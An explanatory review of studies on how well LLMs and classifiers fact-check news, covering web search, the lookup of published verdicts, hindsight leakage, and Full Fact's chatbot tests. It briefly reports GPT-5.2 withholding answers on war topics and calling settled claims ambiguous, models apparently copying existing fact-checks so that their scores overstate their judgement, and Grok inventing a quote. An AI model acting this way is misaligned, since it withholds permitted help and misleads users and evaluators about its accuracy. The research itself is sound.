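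An ageing classifier still beat the LLMs, though 64% is a weak score for practical use. The LLMs were small or old even for early 2025 and had no web access. Twitter rumours from the 2010s are also hard to judge without it, because many are fragments of breaking news whose wording gives no clue to what happened.

### Newer tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a current search-enabled chatbot and a recently trained classifier on the same fresh news. Three tests from 2026 each cover part of this comparison.

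*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of system, but not on fresh news or with live search. It compares fine-tuned classifiers, zero-shot LLMs and purpose-built fact-checking systems on four collections of claims. AVeriTeC, released in 2023, holds 5,783 political and social media claims taken from fact-checking sites. ClimateCheck holds 3,199 climate claims from social media posts. The classifiers saw only the claim, while the systems with evidence searched a fixed set of web pages for AVeriTeC and 394,269 scientific abstracts for ClimateCheck.

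| System | Evidence | AVeriTeC accuracy | AVeriTeC macro-F1 | ClimateCheck accuracy | ClimateCheck macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa, fine-tuned | None | 56.2 | 37.4 | 61.7 | 60.5 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | None | 57.5 | 37.8 | 61.8 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, zero-shot | None | 64.0 | 43.4 | 53.9 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, zero-shot | Retrieved | 70.8 | 43.2 | 34.5 | 32.0 |
| SANCTUARY | Retrieved | 70.9 | 48.2 | 37.0 | 31.5 |

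SANCTUARY was the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking competition built around AVeriTeC. Longformer is a model similar to BERT that handles longer texts. On the political claims, the zero-shot LLM beat both classifiers even without evidence, and retrieval widened its lead in accuracy to 13 points. Nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims are labeled "refuted", so always answering "refuted" would probably do about as well as the classifiers.

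The order reversed on the climate posts, where the classifiers led by a wide margin. Usmanova and colleagues blame the retrieval step, because a joking post with hashtags shares few words with a scientific abstract, so the search returns the wrong papers. The classifiers also scored 60% from the claim alone, which suggests that the wording of these posts is a clue to the label, much as it was in ISOT.

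The paper's figures conflict on whether retrieval hurt Llama on the climate posts. Llama's F1 was 0.45 without evidence and 0.32 with it in the main results, but its per-label F1 scores with evidence average about 0.50, which would mean retrieval helped slightly. The classifiers, at about 0.61, would be ahead in either case. The team treats gaps of less than about five points as noise, after two Claude models reviewed 40 of the errors and both judged 38% of them to be doubtful labels rather than real mistakes.

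They repeated part of the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, on 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 climate claims. Claude again scored lower with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. On the AVeriTeC claims, an agent that could search repeatedly did better than a single search. But Claude read from the same fixed store of documents, and the claims had been public for years.

The other two tests use fresh news and current models but no trained classifier. In *LiveFact*, Xu and colleagues tested 22 LLMs on claims from November 2025 and supplied the evidence, so the models did not have to search. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, scored 72.4%.

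*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs, with and without web search, on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, many of them with images or video. With search, Claude Opus 4.6 sorted 89.6% of the claims correctly into three categories. GPT-4o, the only model also in Xu and Li's test, scored 59.6%. Its 94.6% in 2024 came from short text claims that were mostly fake, whereas half the claims here were sound. The two figures therefore aren't comparable, and the 2024 score is a poor guide to accuracy on a harder, more balanced set of claims.

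VeriTaS could be used for the missing comparison. It has 25 quarterly sets of 1,000 claims, starting in 2020, and Rothermel and colleagues plan to add a new one each quarter until at least the end of 2028. Researchers could fine-tune a classifier on all but the newest set, then test it on that set alongside a chatbot with search. The true claims would need care. Fact-checkers publish so few that LLMs wrote nearly all of them by correcting false ones. The team found no sign that this made them easier for the models it tested, but warns that fine-tuned models might learn to detect traces of the rewriting. A classifier could then score well by recognising which claims an LLM had edited.

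## What web search adds to a model's accuracy

In 2025, DeVerna and colleagues ran their six-label PolitiFact test on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They compared the four models that could search the web with the same or similar models without search. They also built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. For each claim, a program picked the best-matching summaries and added them to the prompt.

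The table shows macro-F1 scores on 6,137 claims for the models tested with search. The columns with summaries show the scores when the program supplied six summaries.

| Model | No help | Search | Summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

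Without help, all the models did badly. The standard ones scored between 0.14 and 0.32. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did little better. The best, OpenAI's o1, reached 0.38. The paper puts the average gain from reasoning at 0.06, but that figure seems to cover only the three models that improved. Including Gemini, which got slightly worse, the average gain was about 0.04.

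The prompt may explain some of these low scores, because it gave the claim and the speaker's name but no date. A model can't judge whether unemployment has fallen since last year, for example, without knowing which year the speaker meant.

GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher with search, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.35 higher. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's search models were separate versions, released in March 2025, several months after the ordinary ones. With Gemini, the researchers could switch search on and off in the same model, and both models scored lower with it on. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the Thinking version never did. DeVerna and colleagues blame trouble finding useful pages. Another possibility is that Gemini rarely searched, because turning search on only permits a model to search.

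### Looking up a published verdict

The claims date from 2007 to October 2024, and PolitiFact had published a verdict on every one of them before the test. Without the summaries, GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim it was judging in 46% of its answers, and the mini version did so in 44%. About 70% of the answers that contained any link included that article.

Looking up the matching article could account for nearly all of GPT-4o mini's improvement with search. GPT-4o mini Search had an accuracy of 61%. If every answer that linked to the matching article was correct, which is the assumption most favourable to the lookup explanation, the model would have been right on about 31% of the remaining claims, close to the 27% it scored without search.

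GPT-4o Search was 77% accurate. The same calculation gives it 57% accuracy on the remaining claims, compared with 27% for GPT-4o without search, so something else must have helped. That may have been real evidence, but Snopes and FactCheck.org were also among the sites the models cited most, and more than a third of the answers had no link showing where the verdict came from.

Finding an existing fact-check is useful because false stories come back, as the Musk headline did in May 2024. But the result is weak evidence of how well the models would have judged the headline in its first three days, before Snopes had checked it. DeVerna and colleagues say they did not test breaking news and suspect the models would do worse on it.

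### Search with the fact-checks removed

Quelle and Bovet (2023) tried to close this loophole in an earlier test, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*. They gave 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each label, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and let the models write their own Google queries. The models saw ten results per query, for up to three rounds, with PolitiFact's pages removed. The table gives percent accuracy, counting "half true" and the labels above it as true and the rest as false. The bottom row is a simple average of the six labels.

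| PolitiFact's label | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with search | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on fire | 92 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| False | 82 | 89 | 88 | 86 |
| Mostly false | 80 | 71 | 69 | 56 |
| Half true | 36 | 52 | 52 | 67 |
| Mostly true | 42 | 67 | 79 | 81 |
| True | 49 | 68 | 71 | 85 |
| Average | 64 | 73 | 75 | 78 |

Search added about ten percentage points to GPT-3.5's accuracy and only three to GPT-4's. Nearly all of the benefit came from claims on the true side of the scale. GPT-4 got ten points better at recognising true claims and four points worse on false ones, mainly because it accepted more of the "mostly false" claims. When all six labels were used, GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 37% to 34% with search. Most of the published percentages are impossible with exactly 500 claims per label, so the figures probably leave out claims on which a model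 answered "uncertain" and may overstate accuracy throughout.

The pattern makes sense because a search often finds the true part of a "mostly false" claim. When the results confirm that a payment or a vote took place, GPT-4 still has to identify what the speaker left out.

Removing PolitiFact from the search results still left some published verdicts. For a claim that the Obama administration had paid Iran a ransom of $400 million, the results included a CNN fact-check of Donald Trump's tweets about it. Other results were too recent. In 2014 the congressman Paul Ryan said that Miller Brewing was no longer an American company, and PolitiFact rated this true because the brewer's parent company was overseas. The search returned pages about later owners, and the model labeled the claim false.

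The test also covered claims in 14 languages, using only GPT-3.5. When the model judged them in the original language, search raised accuracy in 11 languages but F1 in only seven. In Turkish, F1 fell from 82 to 47. Translating the claims into English first usually raised F1, with or without search.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, used a stricter filter. Their search tool blocked 29 fact-checking sites, the fact-checking sections of general news sites, and any page that was undated or dated after the claim. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with this tool, and GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, with its own built-in search, where the filter didn't apply. The scores are accuracy in percent.

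| Collection | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B, filtered search | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4, own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (claims from fact-checkers) | 48 | 58 | 53 | 77 |
| QuanTemp++ (claims with numbers) | 36 | 50 | 44 | 65 |
| ClaimPlus (recent claims) | 34 | 55 | 51 | 67 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 53 | 69 | 79 | 79 |
| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 44 | 42 | 49 | 46 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 41 | 30 | 61 | 56 |
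| Average | 42 | 51 | 56 | 65 |

The Qwen columns are the best evidence here that search does more than find old verdicts. With fact-checks blocked and dates enforced, the model still gained 10 to 21 points on the first four collections. But it started from a low base, and 58% on AVeriTeC is too low to rely on.

GPT-5.4 gained 24 points on AVeriTeC with web search, but it could read the fact-checks. On ClaimPlus, which consists of claims from Google's fact-check search tool, it found every supported claim and never gave that label to any other claim. Without search, only 62% of its "supported" verdicts on ClaimPlus were right. Such a clean result on 48 claims suggests that it looked up the published verdicts. The paper doesn't include a run of GPT-5.4 with the filtered tool, which would have shown how much those verdicts helped.

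Search hurt both models on the climate and health claims, partly because they abstained less. Medical experts had marked 423 of HealthFC's 750 claims as lacking enough evidence. With search, the share of these that GPT-5.4 recognised fell from 60% to 46%, and Qwen's share fell from 35% to 15%. Some of the apparent errors on climate claims may come from the labels, which rest on a handful of Wikipedia passages, while a web search can find more evidence. This explanation is weaker for the health claims, where experts relied on systematic reviews and clinical trials. Models seem more willing to give a verdict after reading ten pages on a subject, even when the pages don't settle the question.

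Training also raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy with the filtered tool from 51% to 70%, above GPT-5.4's 65%. Wang and colleagues used thousands of labelled claims to train it to choose its queries, open pages and decide when to stop. Its lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from QuanTemp++ and SciFact, two of the three collections that supplied training claims. On the three collections that supplied none, the trained model scored 57% and GPT-5.4 scored 56%.

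### Facts that changed after training

Another drawback of old claims is that a large model may remember the answers. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) note in *LiveNewsBench* that leading models could answer 62.5% of SimpleQA, a widely used set of factual questions, without internet access. Such recall makes search look less useful than it is for new events. Rothermel and colleagues found that models made more errors on claims from after their training cutoff. Quelle and Bovet had found no such increase in 2023, so the effect depends on the models and the claims.

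In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as a footballer's club, a company's chief executive or the wording of a drug label. They asked models whether statements giving the old or new value were accurate. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, was right on 55.7% of the claims it judged, barely better than guessing. With its built-in search, it was right on 97.5%, and it gave a definite verdict on 443 claims, up from 345 without search.

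That is a gain of about 42 points under favourable conditions. Each fact had an authoritative page that stated it plainly, and nobody was spreading a false version. The claim "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal", for example, was just out of date. A viral rumour that no outlet has reported is a different problem because no such page exists.

Even so, Luna got the PayPal claim wrong in one trial. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and called the claim accurate, linking to an old article on PayPal's own site. By then, Enrique Lores had been in charge for five months. Luna answered without opening a page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. Across seven model set-ups given the same search results, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page.

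Quelle and Bovet found in 2023 that adding the pages' text did not improve accuracy over using Google's previews alone, but their models could process far less text at once. *Look It Up* (2025) reports that built-in search substantially improved factual accuracy, but that repeated searches brought diminishing returns on fast-changing information, as the model often repeated a poor query.

### Curated summaries, and judging the evidence

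The summaries in DeVerna's test produced the highest scores. They raised macro-F1 by an average of 233%, which Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes as a gain in accuracy. The percentage is large because the starting scores were low. GPT-4o Search, which started at 0.76, improved by 21%, or 0.16 points, and GPT-4o mini Search gained 0.24. GPT-4o mini did better with the summaries alone (0.89) than with summaries and search (0.81), possibly because search added distracting pages.

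DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it, but their experiment can't support so strong a conclusion. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and for 98% of the claims, the six summaries supplied included the one for the matching article. The model had to find the summary that fitted the claim and copy its label. Even then, Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had a macro-F1 of only 0.38. The larger models' 0.90 measures how well they matched and copied. The researchers could have tested judgement by deleting the verdicts and leaving the evidence, though an article's wording would often have given the verdict away.

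The few cases in which the program failed to find the matching summary are the most relevant to news that nobody has checked, because a curated database has no entry for a new rumour until somebody writes one. The models were instructed to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but they often gave a verdict anyway. They also abstained on some claims for which the right summary was present.

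Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separate finding evidence from judging it. They had an open nine-billion-parameter model check 293 claims, first using small sets of passages that human annotators had selected, then using the full collections of about twenty million Wikipedia passages and an archive of web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points with the full collections, so finding the evidence matters a great deal.

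Errors also remained when the system had the evidence it needed. With the small stores, the model had a complete set of evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that came with any. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite verdict, and it had a complete set of evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model itself abstained on 15. On the other 18 it reached a verdict, but automatic rules meant to catch unsupported answers overturned it. On AVeriTeC, the system was 65% accurate when given the annotators' own evidence, and it would have reached about 71% without the rules.

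One test claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The model retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and it correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted. But it then gave "supported" as its verdict. Because there was no supporting passage, the rules changed the answer to "not enough information".

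A nine-billion-parameter model makes some mistakes more often than a leading chatbot would, and some of the losses here come from the rules. However, the researchers gave the same evidence to ten models from eight families, and all ten showed some abstentions and overturned verdicts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy also depends on how the prompt presents the evidence, not only on whether it is there.

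Walters and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in one experiment. They asked models about 50 athletes who had changed clubs, and each question named the former club. When Google's open model Gemma 4 had to find the right page among ten search results, it endorsed the old club 14 times, each time without opening a page. With the right page in its prompt, Gemma made no mistakes, but Qwen3-8B still endorsed the old club in 8 of 49 cases. The researchers tracked how strongly each club's name registered in the layers of the network. In Qwen's failures, the new club was ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers.

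### Which sources the models cite, and their political lean

DeVerna and colleagues also examined the links in the GPT search models' answers. The models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government websites, and PolitiFact was the most cited source. According to Stanford, nearly 99% of the cited sources rated by NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites for reliability, were generally credible. GPT-4o Search still mislabeled 23% of the claims.

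The sources leaned left. The researchers scored websites much as Yang did, by which party's supporters shared their links on Twitter, on a scale from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). The most common score was around −0.3, the same as PolitiFact's. The sources still leaned left when the researchers excluded PolitiFact, and also when they replaced NewsGuard's ratings with a different list.

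They offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The models, or the search engines behind them, may favour left-leaning sites. Or the lean may arise because the more accurate sources also happen to be the ones Democrats share. The score measures a site's audience, not its content, so a neutral article on a site popular with Democrats counts as left-leaning. The choice of test also matters, because a model searching for evidence on PolitiFact claims will naturally end up on fact-checking sites.

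None of this shows that the verdicts leaned left. That would require comparing the models' errors on claims by Democrats and by Republicans, which the paper doesn't report. Even that comparison couldn't reveal any bias that a model shares with PolitiFact, because the test treats PolitiFact's ratings as correct.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field test in which an LLM searched the web and X and wrote 1,614 Community Notes, the short corrections that X users attach to posts and rate for helpfulness. Over three months, 42,521 people rated these notes and 1,332 human-written ones on the same posts. Raters with different political viewpoints rated the LLM's notes more positively and tended to credit them with more neutral language and better sources. The ratings measure how helpful people found a note, so a wrong but convincing note could score well.

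## Judging news before it has been fact-checked

Most of the claims in these tests were months or years old when the models judged them. A model judging an old claim can use information that was not yet available when the claim first appeared. Researchers call this hindsight leakage. It raises test scores and makes a system look better at judging fresh news than it is.

A model may learn how a story turned out from its training text or from search results published after the claim. Researchers exclude later search results by restricting the system to point-in-time evidence, meaning documents published on or before the date of the claim. Information learned in training is harder to exclude, because nobody can reliably delete a story's outcome from a trained model.

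Lu and Setiawan illustrate the problem with the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, which Facebook first banned and later allowed. They date the removals to April 2020, but WTTW's *Facebook Won’t Remove Posts Claiming COVID-19 is Human-Made* puts the ban in February 2021. That fits Facebook's page on its COVID-19 policies, which announces a wider set of removals on 8 February 2021 (Rosen (2020), in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). Facebook lifted the ban on 26 May 2021 because of "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". The claim was still unproved, but people no longer treated the matter as settled, and Morris (2021), in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made*, reported that questions about the origin had become more pronounced over the previous week.

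A system that checked the claim in March 2021 could have used only what existed then. A chatbot tested on the same claim today was trained on years of later argument and can find more by searching. If it answers that the claim is unproven, that answer may come from weighing the early evidence well or just from the later argument, and its accuracy score doesn't show which.

### What later pages add to a score

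Lu and Setiawan measured the effect of later pages on AVeriTeC, the collection of claims from fact-checking sites. AVeriTeC includes evidence from web pages but not the pages' dates, so they had to recover the dates. They found a usable date in the web address or the page's code for 2,232 of 5,565 pieces of evidence, about 40%. For another 40% they had only the date on which a web archive saved a copy, and the page may have appeared earlier. The rest had no date. Among the pieces with a usable date, 19% were newer than the claim.

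They then gave 2,513 claims to Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, with up to five pieces of evidence for each, and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. One run included evidence of any date, while the other included only evidence that they could date to the day of the claim or earlier. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Claims | Number | Evidence of any date | Point-in-time evidence | Gap in points |
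|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some datable earlier evidence | 1,152 | 0.855 | 0.824 | 3.1 |
| No datable earlier evidence | 1,361 | 0.835 | 0.746 | 9.0 |
| All | 2,513 | 0.844 | 0.782 | 6.3 |

Only the 3.1 points are hindsight in the strict sense, because they come from claims that had evidence in both runs. For the other 1,361 claims, the model had no evidence in the point-in-time run, so the nine-point gap mostly measures the value of having any evidence at all. The 3.1 points are an upper limit, because the date rule also excluded undated pages that may have been old enough.

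With no evidence for any claim, Qwen3-14B was right 75.3% of the time. The datable earlier pages therefore added about three points and the other pages another six, so roughly two-thirds of the benefit came from pages that a checker might not have had on the day. The gap did not come from the model's memory, since it grew from 7.9 to 9.0 points of macro-F1 when Lu and Setiawan told the model to rely only on the evidence.

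There was no such gap on QuanTemp++, the collection of claims with numbers, where the two runs differed by 0.05 points. Only 4% of the evidence there is newer than the claim it belongs to, and for 70% of the claims the model received the same five pieces of evidence both times, so the two runs were nearly the same experiment. This result doesn't mean that numerical claims are immune to hindsight, because the amount of hindsight in a test depends on how its makers gathered the evidence.

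The study's weak point is how it dates evidence. Lu and Setiawan didn't check a sample of the dates by hand. Social media posts and pages behind paywalls often had no date, which is one reason why 54% of the claims had no earlier evidence. The dates for QuanTemp++ came mainly from web addresses and search snippets, so the two collections aren't strictly comparable. Lu and Setiawan also ask whether good evidence usually exists when a false claim starts to spread, which they consider more important than any single system's score. If it usually doesn't exist, no system limited to point-in-time evidence can do very well.

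### Why date filters let later pages through

Researchers who let a system search the live web usually rely on the search engine's own date filter to exclude later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. For 393 forecasting questions with known answers, they searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before the day each question opened. An LLM then scored how much each page revealed about the answer. On 134 pages that people also scored, the LLM's score matched theirs 76% of the time, and most of its errors were small.

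About a third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after the cutoff. At least one page contained a major clue for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

The most obvious cause is that people update old pages. One question, opened in 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile-tracking site first published in 2017, which had since been updated to list launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 news article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages carry the wrong date, such as one that gave its last update as 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by omission.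 For a question about a war between the United States and Iran by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

Facebook's page about its COVID-19 policies has the same defect. The company published it in April 2020 and kept adding updates at the top. A filter that goes by publication date would accept the page as evidence from 2020, although its opening lines report the reversal of May 2021. A current list of Disney's businesses would settle the Musk headline without mentioning it, because the list would show that no sale took place.

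The order of search results can also leak information, even when every page is old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "October 7" with the results limited to dates before 2022. The top results were about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas did not attack Israel until 7 October 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit returned ordinary pages about the date.

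To measure how much leaked answers improve forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with only pages that didn't leak the answer, about the same as the 0.244 it scored with no pages. With pages that contained strong clues, it scored 0.108. The size of this improvement is close to a worst case, because they chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer.

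These were forecasting questions, and checking a claim about something that has already happened should usually depend less on later pages. But fact-checking researchers use the same filters, and El Lahib and colleagues name AVeriTeC's makers among them. The earlier tests with a date limit, such as OpenFC and ZoFia, probably let in some later pages too, so their reported gains from search may be slightly too large. The leak was smaller for newer questions, affecting about 46% of Google's pages for questions opened in 2021 and 2022 and 27% for those opened in 2025. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen, dated copy of the web instead. The other way to avoid the leak is to ask the system while the news is still fresh and record its answer.

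### Outcomes remembered from training

To check whether Qwen3-14B was relying on remembered outcomes, Lu and Setiawan had it judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without any evidence, then judge them again with the names and dates replaced by placeholders. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, which is what a program would score by always answering "false". Recall on the true claims fell much more, from 0.42 to 0.13, but the accuracy figure hid this because recall on the false claims rose from 0.85 to 0.94. For example, the model rated the true claim that the rapper Kanye West was running for president in the 2020 election as certainly true when the names were visible and certainly false when they weren't.

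Removing names also makes a claim harder to understand, so recall might have fallen even if the model had not memorized any outcomes. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model whose training text ends in December 2017, before nearly all of the claims. Its recall on true claims rose from 0.39 to 0.69 without the names. Recall for Microsoft's phi-4, a newer model trained on text from after the events, fell from 0.28 to 0.04, as it had for Qwen3-14B. Lu and Setiawan conclude that memorized outcomes account for most of the fall.

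That conclusion is probably too strong. GPT-2-XL judged 60.6% of the claims correctly, which is worse than always answering "false", so it had little useful knowledge of any kind to lose. Even a model that knew a lot about Russia up to 2019 and nothing afterwards would find it easier to judge "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" than the version with placeholders, in which the software had mistaken COVID-19 for a person.

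*LiveFact* provides a rough check. Xu and colleagues replaced the names in its claims and evidence with invented ones to see whether models were relying on memory. One model they tested, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B, can't have remembered how the stories ended, because the news dates from November 2025. Even so, with evidence from the day of the headline, replacing the names lowered its accuracy from 75% to 70%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 50% to 48%. Real names evidently help a model a little for reasons other than remembering outcomes, and those reasons must account for some of the loss that Lu and Setiawan measured.

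Lu and Setiawan also tried to remove the outcomes that Qwen3-14B had memorized. A small network condensed the numbers the model produces internally for each claim into a short list, from which a classifier predicted the verdict. They then measured how much information the list held about the eventual outcome beyond what was in the evidence. Shortening the list from eight numbers to two cut that measure from 0.168 to 0.046, while macro-F1 fell from 0.607 to 0.577. Some leakage remained even with a single number, which lowered accuracy far more. A cleaner solution is to test models on claims from after their training cutoff. Lu and Setiawan write that nobody has yet collected such claims together with dated evidence, but *LiveFact* comes close.

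### Evidence that arrives day by day

Xu and colleagues took the events in *LiveFact* from the world section of Google News. One of the models they tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose training cutoff was August 2025. For each claim, a model received a short background note and the evidence available three days before the headline, on the same day, or three days after. The evidence was a list of page titles with sources and dates, drawn from an average of 34 pages per event, and the models did not search the web themselves.

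The table gives percent accuracy against the test's two answer keys, one for the final truth and one for what the evidence so far could support. The last two rows are for a program that always answers "ambiguous".

| Model | Answer key | Three days before | Day of headline | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Final truth | 52.3 | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | Evidence so far | 66.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
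| GPT-5.2 | Final truth | 47.6 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Evidence so far | 80.7 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| Always "ambiguous" | Final truth | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Always "ambiguous" | Evidence so far | 84.2 | 36.4 | 33.9 |

At the earliest point, a program that always abstained would beat every model on the second key. Qwen3-32B came closest of the 18 models in the main comparison, scoring 82.8%. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 23.7% because it kept calling claims real or fake when the evidence couldn't settle them. GPT-5.2 had the highest macro-F1, 0.64, more than twice what constant abstention would get, so it identified some of the claims that the early evidence had already settled.

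The earliest point, three days before the headline, is an odd test of fresh news because most of the events had not happened yet. OpenAI's o4-mini, the LLM that wrote the claims, worked from coverage that included reports from after the headline. Scores at that point are useful for showing whether a model admits that it doesn't know, but the day of the headline is much closer to what a reader faces.

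By that day Qwen3-235B was ahead of GPT-5.2, whose caution had helped it earlier but was now lowering its score. Xu and colleagues looked at the 1,390 claims whose correct label on that day was "fake". GPT-5.2 labeled 83% of them fake, three real and 147 ambiguous. For the other 83 it returned nothing, apparently because subjects such as war triggered its safety filters. Of the claims it labeled either fake or real, it got 99.7% right.

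Some of the 147 may not be mistakes. One claim was that a senior American diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered that the coverage did not clearly support this and called it ambiguous. Xu and colleagues count that as excessive caution because, in their view, the evidence contradicted the claim. But the model had only the titles of news pages, which can seldom rule out a private demand.

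This kind of dispute is likely because o4-mini invented the details in the ambiguous claims as well as the fake ones. For a story about Chinese astronauts stranded in orbit, the fake claim cited a leaked bulletin on how much emergency oxygen they had used. The ambiguous claim was that China had delayed a docking by 45 minutes to suit the evening television news. A reader who had seen only headlines would have little reason to call one fake and the other undecidable.

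Xu and colleagues repeated the test with 4,222 claims from December 2025 and eight open models. Scored against the second key, Qwen3-235B got 62.7%, 78.6% and 80.5% at the three time points, close to its November results. Always abstaining would have scored 83.7% at the earliest point, again beating every model. Xu and colleagues gathered the evidence within weeks of the events and showed the models only titles, so later information was much less likely to reach the models than in the tests with old claims.

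### Before and after a fact-check

In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began testing chatbots on real rumours. Whenever its reporters were about to publish a fact-check, they wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini. They asked it again after publication. In August 2026, Full Fact published the results of the first five months, with a list of 39 major errors.

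Full Fact's list of chatbot errors has 39 entries, 33 from before the fact-checks and six from after. Many entries cover more than one model. About 27 of the 33 earlier entries concern a picture or video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of the broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and Grok mistook footage of a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for a fire in Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so nobody can work out an error rate from the list.

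The models' answers often improved once a fact-check was published. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, and so did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election victory celebration. Grok stopped describing an AI-generated picture of a Jewish charity's ambulances burning as real, and referred to Full Fact's article in its new answer.

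Other errors persisted. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real, although Grok and another Gemini model now gave the corrected answer. Grok still described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to label genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

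In one case, Grok's second answer contained a new error. Asked whether Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, had banned the mayor of New York, Zohran Mamdani, from the country, Grok correctly answered no but attributed to Mamdani a remark he had never made. When asked again after the fact-check appeared, it dropped the remark but wrongly claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. It may have been relying on training text from before he took office.

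If Full Fact repeated every question, 27 of the 33 original entries had no counterpart after publication. This large improvement suggests that these models depend heavily on someone else having already checked a claim. The size of the effect is uncertain because Full Fact chose claims that were circulating widely and were difficult enough to need an article.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its API instead of the ChatGPT app, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. The second objection is fair. Before the fact-check was published, ChatGPT described an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan as a car boot sale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as the back of a bus, which suggests that the models may never have received the picture. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its website consistently debunked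 the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the retest shows that Gemini can find a correction but not what it would have answered beforehand.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

Millions of people now see such verdicts without opening a chatbot. On X, a user can reply to any post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer. In an early 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of everything users asked the two bots. Users who asked Grok were more often Republicans and those who asked Perplexity more often Democrats, but both groups asked more often about posts by Republicans.

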